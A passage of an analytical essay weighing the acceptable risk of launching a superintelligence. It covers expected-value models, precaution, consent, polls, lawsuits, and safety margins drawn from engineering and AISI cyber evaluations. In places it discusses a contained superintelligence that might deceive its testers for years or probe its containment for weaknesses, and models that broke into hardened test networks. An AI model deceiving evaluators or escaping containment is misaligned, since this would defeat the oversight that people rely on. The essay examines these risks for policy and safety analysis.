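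Other critics have built a thought experiment from the model's arithmetic. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call the second deal monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could rebuild. Jones, whose model also treats the two kinds of risk alike, acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that this would lower the acceptable risk.

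Bostrom has replied that deliberately killing people may be different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that a lottery with a few winners produces a much more unequal world. These points explain why the second deal seems so repellent, but they don't make the first one attractive.

His broader defence is that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a better view and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that it describes politics better than the alternative, since governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in a million years. That is fair, and the calculation helps show why a dying person might want superintelligence soon. But its answer follows mostly from its assumptions, because a very large gamble is bound to look worthwhile if only the lifespans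 of living people count and only superintelligence can lengthen them much.

The second assumption is also open to question, because comparing now with never leaves out a world in which weaker AI and ordinary research make people live much longer without a superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if ageing slowed by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today, but he treats this case as a variation and gives it no probability. He doubts that weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, because new drugs need long trials and then take time to reach everyone. But if medicine developed without superintelligence raised the average remaining lifespan to 200 years, the launch threshold at 10% yearly safety progress would fall from 19% to about 4%.

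### When future people count

Philosophers disagree about whether people who might never exist should count in this decision. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* sets out the intuitions on each side. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable. But failing to create a happy person leaves no existing person worse off, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. Pummer defends a person-affecting view along these lines in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Someone who never comes to exist has no complaint, unlike a drowning stranger whom someone fails to rescue.

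For anyone who does count future people, the acceptable risk can fall very quickly. Suppose that humanity has a long future if it survives, and that these later lives would be equally good with or without a superintelligence. Let F be the number of years of future people's lives at stake for each person alive today. Launching is then better on average if

(1 − *x*)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F

*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + F)

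If each future person lives for 73 years, today's global average, the thresholds are as follows:

| Future people for each person alive today | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 18,600 | 0.1% |
| 1.25 million | 0.0015% |

At today's birth rate, it would take a little over a million years for 18,600 people to be born for each person now alive. The last row comes from an earlier Bostrom paper, published in 2013 and quoted by Häggström. Bostrom wrote there that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, or 1.25 million for each person alive. *It's good to create happy people* suggests that the far future could contain around 10⁵² people, which would make almost any avoidable risk unacceptable.

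We should have little confidence in numbers like 10⁵², because they depend on humanity spreading through space and flourishing there for a very long time. But the result holds for much smaller numbers, even if future people count for less than living people. If there will be 10¹⁶ future people and each counts for a thousandth as much as a living person, the threshold is still only about 1.5%.

A small sacrifice by people alive today could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 50% and safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time for them to launch a superintelligence would be after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, and they would gain an average of 774 more years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%.

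The calculation behind the table assumes that future people would gain nothing from superintelligence. Jones's second model shows how much this assumption can matter. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the highest risk worth taking. At a risk aversion of 2, the limit for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the weight on the future grows. But if AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

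That last result supports taking the bet only on the assumption that mortality would never fall without AI. If people would find the same treatments anyway, 50 or 500 years later, going ahead now benefits only the generations in between, while extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. For someone who cares about the whole future, the gain from launching earlier is small compared with the gain from launching safely.

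Waiting is not perfectly safe for future generations either, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity first, and a friendly superintelligence might prevent that. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs this background danger against the danger of the launch, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. The basic calculation resembles Bostrom's, with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, *h*, in place of the yearly death rate. If a successful launch would remove that danger completely, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

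*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *r*)

Suppose again that safety research removes 10% of the risk each year. If other dangers have a 0.3% chance of ending humanity each year, the threshold is about 2.8%. If that chance is 0.1%, the threshold falls to about 0.9%. With the same rate of safety progress, the threshold is 19% when the harm of waiting is that individuals die. Someone who cares about humanity's whole future would reach a threshold of 0.1% only if they put the other dangers at about 0.01% a year.

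## Are there reasons to refuse the bet whatever its expected value?

The highest risks that Jones and Bostrom could justify ranged from about 2% to 97%, all based on weighing average gains against average losses. Someone could accept those calculations and still refuse the bet, because averages leave out whether humanity could recover from losing, how little anyone knows about the odds, whether the decision could wait, and whether the people at risk have consented.

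### Ruin

A gambler who stakes everything on every round of a favourable game will almost certainly end up with nothing. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much to stake instead. Suppose a bet wins with probability *p* and pays a profit of *b* dollars for each dollar staked. A gambler who stakes a fraction *f* of their money multiplies it by 1 + *bf* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Over many rounds, the money grows fastest if *f* maximises the average logarithm of these two factors:

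*p* ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

The best fraction is then

*f*\* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*

In a game that triples the stake with probability 60% and otherwise loses it, *b* is 2 and the Kelly stake is 40% of the gambler's current money each round. A gambler who stakes this much and wins six of ten rounds ends with about 4.4 times the starting sum.

A bettor following the Kelly rule never stakes everything on an uncertain bet. The recommended fraction is always smaller than the chance of winning, so no prize is large enough to justify staking more than 60% in this game. As *f* approaches 1, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth after a loss falls without limit, and no number of wins can make up for losing everything. The bet on superintelligence stakes everything, so a bettor following the Kelly rule would refuse it unless winning were certain.

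That conclusion is too strong. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that fast long-run growth is only one thing a person might want. The rule also assumes that the gambler can keep the rest of the money safe. Humanity has no such reserve, because a war or a pandemic could destroy humanity even if nobody built a superintelligence. When every option carries some chance of ruin, the rule scores them all as infinitely bad and can't rank them.

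A better argument is that people tend to repeat bets they have survived. Taleb, Read and colleagues point out in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that if a small one-off risk of ruin seems reasonable, the next one will too, and the total risk then approaches 100%. Häggström applies this to new AI models. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one company's release, it is presumably acceptable for the next release and for every rival's. The chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of extinction is 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. To keep the total risk for 35 releases to 2%, the risk of each would have to be below about 0.06%.

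The total risk from repeated releases doesn't always approach certainty. If the risk started at 2% and halved with every release, the total would never reach 4%. A single bet could also end other risks. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.3% chance of destroying humanity each year. Within seven years, they would pose a greater total risk than a bet with a 2% chance of destroying humanity. If that bet removed all of them, it would raise the chance of surviving the next 500 years from 22% to 98%.

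This is a good reply for an aligned superintelligence but a weak one for the bet on inability. To end wars and engineered pandemics, a superintelligence would need great influence over the world, but containing it means withholding that influence. Its operators would also have to keep it contained every day it existed, so launching it would start a new series of risks.

### Precaution

Taleb and colleagues turn the argument about ruin into a policy rule. If an action might cause severe harm to the public as a whole, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes it. The rule covers damage that could spread through connected systems and become irreversible. Where the harm would stay local and people could recover, they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They also treat some natural risks as practically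 zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years.

By these tests, superintelligence is a clear case for precaution. Defeat would be global and permanent, and no natural record suggests that such systems are harmless. Taleb and colleagues would not accept a long run without disaster as evidence of safety either, because evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful.

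Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They measure harm by adding up the damage over all the time it lasts, which makes permanent ruin infinitely bad. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. But humanity will not last for ever even if everything goes well, so the loss would be finite, though vast. The argument would also condemn every possible action, including staying at home, because each has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Häggström notes that even crossing a street could set one off, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War.

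Taleb and colleagues avoid this result by counting only "genuine" risks of ruin, but then someone has to decide which risks are genuine. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops. Two years later, a review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from such crops was less safe than other food. Following the principle can therefore mean sacrificing something over a danger nobody has demonstrated, although the review doesn't refute a worry about rare, global harm. The danger from superintelligence is easier to take seriously because several of the people trying to build it say it could end in disaster.

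The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised broad versions of the precautionary principle. He argues that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against all risk forbids every option, including doing nothing. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends a narrower version, under which governments should take special measures against a catastrophe even when they cannot estimate its probability reliably, but should consider what the measures cost and what new dangers they bring. In extreme cases, where nobody can assign probabilities at all, governments might follow "maximin" and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

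Maximin seems to favor not launching, since the worst result of launching is defeat and the worst result of not launching is apparently that life goes on as before. Bostrom disputes the second claim. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone now alive will eventually die. But a world in which people grow old and their children take over is very different from one in which nobody is left.

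A better version of the reply is that other dangers could also end humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. If extinction is the worst outcome whether or not anyone launches a superintelligence, maximin ranks the two choices equally, and people still have to compare probabilities.

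That comparison doesn't obviously favour the bet. Ord put the chance of a catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, three times his figure for pandemics, and vaccines and better monitoring can reduce the danger from pandemics without a superintelligence. The reply is a weaker objection to Sunstein's version of precaution than to Taleb and colleagues' version, because Sunstein's already takes the dangers of caution into account. His version creates a strong presumption against the bet, but good evidence that refusing is more dangerous could still overcome it.

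### Keeping the option to decide later

People who decline to launch a superintelligence this year can still launch it next year, but a defeated humanity could not undo a launch. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this difference matters, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. If people expect to learn more, an irreversible choice has a hidden downside, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

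Suppose again that success is worth +1, defeat −20 and never launching 0. Containment is equally likely to be sound, with a 0.1% risk of defeat, or flawed, with a 9% risk. Launching is worth +0.979 if it is sound and −0.89 if it is flawed, so launching now is worth on average

0.5 × 0.979 + 0.5 × (−0.89) ≈ +0.04

That is slightly better than never launching. Now suppose that five years of research would reveal whether containment was sound, and that the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit of success. People would then launch only if it was sound, and waiting would be worth

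0.5 × (0.999 × 0.9 − 0.001 × 20) ≈ +0.44

Waiting is about ten times as good. Launching at once would be better only if the delay used up almost nine-tenths of the benefit.

Waiting can also do great harm, though. Sunstein accepts that both sides of a decision can involve irreversible losses, and every death during the delay is one. At the current rate, about 310 million people would die in five years. If a superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would have to cut the chance of everyone dying by about four percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. In the example, it cuts that chance by 4.5 points, from 4.55% to 0.05%, so waiting saves only slightly more lives than it loses.

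Counting deaths in this way overstates the harm of waiting, because no superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day. Most of the people who died during the delay would also be old, while defeat could kill the young as well. But more people would die waiting if containment turned out to be flawed and engineers had to rebuild it.

Waiting also has no option value if nobody learns anything from it. A superintelligence that could deceive its testers for five weeks might deceive them for five years, and then the delay would be a pure loss. Time is more useful for work that doesn't depend on the system's honesty, such as proofs about the barriers or attempts by outsiders to find mistakes in the safety case. The option to wait lasts only until somebody else launches a superintelligence.

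### Consent

Häggström begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But the driver at least asks, whereas the head of an AI company has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

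The jump is a terrible bet even without the question of consent. If each of the four people in the car has 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death means they lose 1.6 years between them on average, to save a total of 20 minutes. A better test of whether consent matters in itself is a version in which one passenger is having a heart attack, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise that passenger's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The jump would then save 0.10 lives on average and lose 0.04. The others might well agree to it, but a driver who jumped without asking would still wrong them.

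Getting consent from eight billion people is much harder than getting it from three passengers. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient can refuse. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites, saw a problem with extending this idea to large engineering projects, because almost none could go ahead if everyone affected had a veto. Even if only one person in a million objected to a superintelligence, there would be 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson also thinks that if individuals cannot opt out, what they have given should not be called "informed consent". Societies have built railways, dams and power stations without unanimous agreement, and most people are better off for it.

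As an alternative, Hansson suggested in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also travel by road or buy things that arrive by road. The bet on superintelligence might pass this test if everyone shared in the benefits, but at present a few companies and their governments would decide who benefits.

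Häggström also thinks a veto for everyone would go too far. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That would make a launch much more legitimate, but people who voted against it would face the same danger as everyone else, and children and future generations would have no vote. No existing institution could hold such a vote. Lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to a company launching on its own authority than to anyone ever launching.

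### A statement, some polls and a lawsuit

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which asks for both precaution and consent. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists in the field agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public is firmly in favour. Early supporters ranged from Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

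*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is fair, but a condition that nobody can meet works like a ban. The statement also gives no numbers, so scientists could agree that a system was "safe" while some meant a 1% risk and others meant one in a million. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

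Public support looks weak in the United States, where most of the available polls come from. In the institute's own poll, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that 95% would include anyone who was unsure.

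Pollsters who aren't promoting a campaign have also found concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll from the same month in which 48% wanted a pause in AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

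Other answers show that many people also want the benefits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 37% disagreed. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Some of those who said extinction was likely may not have meant it literally, or may have doubted that politicians could do anything about it.

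None of these figures gives the highest probability of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who wants a pause might accept a risk of 1%, one in a million or none at all. Americans are also only about 4% of the people a superintelligence would put at risk.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They also rely on warnings from the companies' own leaders, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in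 four.

CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes the complaint as saying that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Anyone who takes the cautious version of the bet has to believe nearly the opposite about a far more capable system. The court may never rule on that question, because the case could be decided on harm that AI systems have already done, such as recent cyberattacks, which is easier to prove than a risk of extinction.

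State governments have brought similar cases. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned. Some paying subscribers have sued for the opposite reason. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they say the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, though they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

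### Pascal's mugging

Refusing a bet because the possible loss is enormous can also go too far. In Bostrom's 2009 story, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the trade worthwhile on average, so Pascal has to hand over the wallet if he always follows expected value.

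Threats can work in the same way. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, the average rises to ten billion. He would give the 8,000 deaths very serious weight, but he isn't prepared to forbid a release on that calculation alone. With 10⁵² future people, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction would mean 10²² deaths on average, and by the same reasoning it would be wrong to cross the street if doing so carried that chance.

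A 2% risk of defeat, or even a 0.1% risk, is too large for refusing it to count as a case of Pascal's mugging. People routinely guard against far smaller dangers. Most drivers in the United States wear a seat belt, although a ten-mile drive has only about a one in ten million chance of killing them. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids, even though Ord estimates only about a one in a million chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century.

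The worry about mugging becomes reasonable somewhere below those figures, perhaps at around one in a billion, though there is no exact line. Probabilities that small are mostly guesses, and equally far-fetched stories often support the opposite choice. For someone who counts 10⁵² future people, a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a superintelligence would destroy them all is a reason to refuse, but an equal chance that it would save them all is just as strong a reason to launch. A developer who promised a good enough future could use the same reasoning to justify almost any risk.

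One remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If success is worth +1 and defeat −20, a one in a billion chance of defeat lowers the value of the bet by only about 0.00000002, while a 9% chance lowers it by 1.89. People who refused the bet over a one in a billion risk would then give up a great deal for almost nothing. But a developer would find it very hard to show that the risk was that low, because the safety case itself could be wrong.

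## What safety margin would be enough?

Engineers expect some of their calculations to be wrong, so they build things stronger than the calculations require. They describe the extra strength with a ratio called the safety factor:

safety factor = strength / expected load

A rope that breaks at 1,000 kilograms and carries 200 has a safety factor of 5. Airliner structures usually have a factor of only 1.5 over the heaviest load engineers expect, because extra weight burns fuel and inspectors check the parts often. Passenger lift ropes may have a factor of about 10. "Safety margin" is the more general term for the gap people deliberately leave between the expected demand on a safeguard and the point where it fails.

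Spare strength protects against unusually heavy loads, weak materials and mistakes nobody has noticed. In 1878 inspectors found that a contractor had been supplying bad wire for the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge. The chief engineer, Washington Roebling, had designed the cables to be six times as strong as necessary. He calculated that even with the bad wire they would be about five times as strong as necessary, so the wire stayed in, and the bridge is still standing.

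A little extra strength can make failure much less likely. Suppose that the loads on structures and the strength of finished structures both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 20% and 10% of their averages. With a safety factor of 1.5, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about 2.3%. It falls to about one in 5,000 with a factor of 2, and about one in 70 million with a factor of 3.

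That calculation works for wind and traffic, which aren't aimed at the weakest part of a bridge. If a bridge has 1,000 joints and one is defective, a load that would break only the defective joint, landing on a joint at random, causes a failure one time in 1,000. An enemy who has studied the drawings and found the defect can cause a failure almost every time, even if the other 999 joints are made twice as strong. A superintelligence could study its containment in the same way. Nobody knows how to measure the "load" it would put on a barrier, so a claim that containment was three times as strong as necessary would have no clear meaning.

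The habit behind the safety factor is still worth copying. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* points out that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important, and prepare both to catch the omission and to prevent a catastrophe if they don't. AI developers could do the same by keeping a margin in probability, requiring the estimated risk to be much lower than the most they could accept. They could also keep a margin in capability, by stopping well short of the level at which a system becomes dangerous, and a margin in time, by making sure better defences will be ready before any system reaches that level.

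### Limits for reactors, airliners and AI

Some industries already work to numerical limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for failures that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. Each type of failure must be expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this limit on experience. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators allowed one accident from such faults in ten million hours and divided that among roughly 100 types of failure.

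US regulators aim for severe damage to a nuclear reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. The industry's record is worse than the first goal. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima badly damaged the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Many of those reactors were designed before the goals existed, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a safety target as the actual accident rate.

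Proposals for AI vary far more. The ceiling of 0.1% is among the looser ones. Stuart Russell has suggested in interviews that the acceptable chance of human extinction is something like one in 100 million a year. Even ten times that risk would be 10,000 times lower than 0.1%. Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" is 25 million times Russell's limit, but it isn't a yearly figure and may include outcomes milder than extinction.

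The limits are easier to compare over the same period. The table assumes that an airliner carries 200 people and stays in the air all year, and that defeat by a superintelligence would kill eight billion people.

| Limit | Risk per year | Average deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, one type of system failure | 0.0009% | 0.002 |
| Airliner, all system failures together | 0.09% | 0.2 |
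| Superintelligence, 0.1% ceiling | 0.1% | 8 million |
| Superintelligence, Russell's limit | 0.000001% | 80 |

So 0.1% a year is about the standard regulators apply to the systems of a single aircraft. That seems much too loose for a machine that could permanently defeat everyone. Superintelligence could bring far larger benefits than a flight, which is a reason to accept somewhat more risk, but even Russell's limit allows an average of 80 deaths a year.

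Nobody could show that a superintelligence met a strict limit on risk. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators find out fairly soon if their estimates are badly wrong. For a superintelligence, the chance of a mistake in the argument behind an estimate would be far greater than one in 100 million, so an estimate that low couldn't be relied on. Koessler and colleagues see the same trade-off in present-day AI, where a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on what a model can do, but harder to check reliably. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then base most of their decisions on those capabilities.

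Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, likewise say it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look instead at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power organise risk management as a whole, which is probably the more useful comparison. In addition to the one-in-a-billion figure, aviation regulators require that no single fault can bring down the aircraft, a rule engineers can check without estimating any probability.

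### Margins in capability and in time

To keep a margin in capability, a developer needs to measure what its systems can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures cybersecurity capability by the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the recorded or estimated time that human experts take to do it. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months.

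If ability doubles every *T* months, the time left before a system reaches a dangerous level is

months left = *T* × log₂(dangerous level / present level)

Suppose the best model can do four-hour tasks, and developers think the danger begins at 32 hours. Task length would have to double three times, which would take 14.1 months at AISI's February rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. Now suppose the tests show only half of what the model can do. It can then already do eight-hour tasks, and the two remaining doublings would take 9.4 months.

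| Ability doubles every | Months left if the tests are accurate | Months left if they show half the real ability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 | 16 |
| 4.7 months | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 4.2 months | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| 2.35 months (twice AISI's February pace) | 7.1 | 4.7 |

The 32-hour threshold is invented, and nobody knows what length of cyber task, if any, would correspond to being able to defeat humanity. But whatever the threshold, tests that show half of a model's real ability overstate the time left by one doubling time. A model that seemed to be one doubling away from the threshold would already have reached it. Suppose developers need a year to build and check better barriers. In the second row, accurate tests would let them finish two months before the model reached the threshold, but with the misleading tests they would finish almost three months after.

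Developers can turn the formula round to find out how early they would have to stop. To be sure of *L* months' warning when the real ability may be *u* times the measured one, they need

dangerous level / measured level = *u* × 2^(*L*/*T*)

If developers want a year's warning, their tests show half of the real ability, and ability doubles every 4.7 months, they would have to stop when measured ability was about a twelfth of the dangerous level. If ability doubled twice as fast, they would have to stop at about a seventieth. A fixed margin therefore gives less warning whenever progress speeds up.

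An evaluator could quite plausibly underestimate a model's ability by half. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in these tests so that it can compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limit. Both it and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the February trend. A later version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on AISI's simulated company networks, so ability can rise without a new model being announced.

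Tests can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. AISI's tasks are self-contained, cover only some of the skills a real attacker needs, and don't show how a model would fare against a well-defended organisation. Developers might therefore have more time than the table suggests, but they would be unwise to plan on it.

None of this gives a safety margin to someone who has already built a superintelligence, because a system far better than people at almost everything is presumably past any sensible danger threshold. People can keep a margin in capability only before they build such a system, and anyone who takes the bet has decided not to keep one.

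### A test network that was supposed to last

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder simulation, called Zero Energy. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed there, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

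On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved the simulation. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Its fastest run took a little over five hours, and the median run cost $168.

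Some of those conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automatic protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders or responding to them.
- Some standard security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
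- A setup error let the models start with more access than AISI intended, though without any login details.

On the other hand, nobody had planted a way in, no human helped, and the models had no internet access. During the test, the models did original security research, which AISI had not seen in tests on its earlier networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But the centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

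The models were told to attack a network, so the test doesn't show that either could escape from its own containment. It is better evidence of how quickly a claim that AI can't do something can become false. The claim "OpenAI's models cannot break into a network like this" would have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol and completely wrong about its successor. Because Sol never succeeded, its results didn't show how close the next model was, and a jump from zero to a perfect score in one generation leaves no time to react.

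The claim can become outdated even when the model stays the same. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, found that the model could find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Less than three months later, the same model succeeded in every completed run on a hardened network. The two results don't contradict each other, because Irregular used different targets and AISI's setup error may have helped the model. But a developer who had relied on the September result alone would have been too confident in the model's limits.

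AISI specialises in this kind of testing and built the network itself, but still misjudged how long the network would last. A superintelligence would be harder to forecast because its testers would know much less about what it might try.

### What the EU Code and company frameworks say

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly includes a safety margin. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing an advanced model, signatories have to compare each serious risk with tiers they defined in advance, usually by what a model can do. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they also have to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in their tests and the possibility that safeguards will fail. The margin is also meant to allow for abilities that a model gains after the assessment. For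 tiers that no existing model has reached, signatories estimate when they expect their models to reach them, which amounts to estimating their margin in time.

These requirements are sensible and address the main mistake in the worked example, but the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company proposes its own tiers, decides which are acceptable and chooses its margin, subject to review by the EU's AI Office. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one accepted a thousand times as much risk as the other.

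Following the Code on paper doesn't guarantee much either. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework, based mainly on the Code, that companies could adapt, but said it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Companies' frameworks mostly set thresholds for capability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said before release that it could not rule out "Critical". If a company acts whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it keeps a margin, because it doesn't wait for proof. But models went from "High" to possibly "Critical" in one generation, so the margin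 between the two levels was small.

Some earlier frameworks scheduled tests according to increases in computing power. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective" computing power, which also counts improvements in software. Google DeepMind, in its first framework in 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Such an interval is safe only if the margin is larger than what a model can gain between tests. A developer that kept a fourfold margin but tested after every sixfold increase could pass the danger threshold without noticing.

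None of these thresholds defines how much risk of defeat is acceptable. Anthropic's recent risk reports use words such as "very low" and "low", which reflect the uncertainty but are difficult to hold anyone to.

### Who would set the limit in the United States?

American developers decide for themselves how much risk to take. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, but it consists largely of voluntary measures such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

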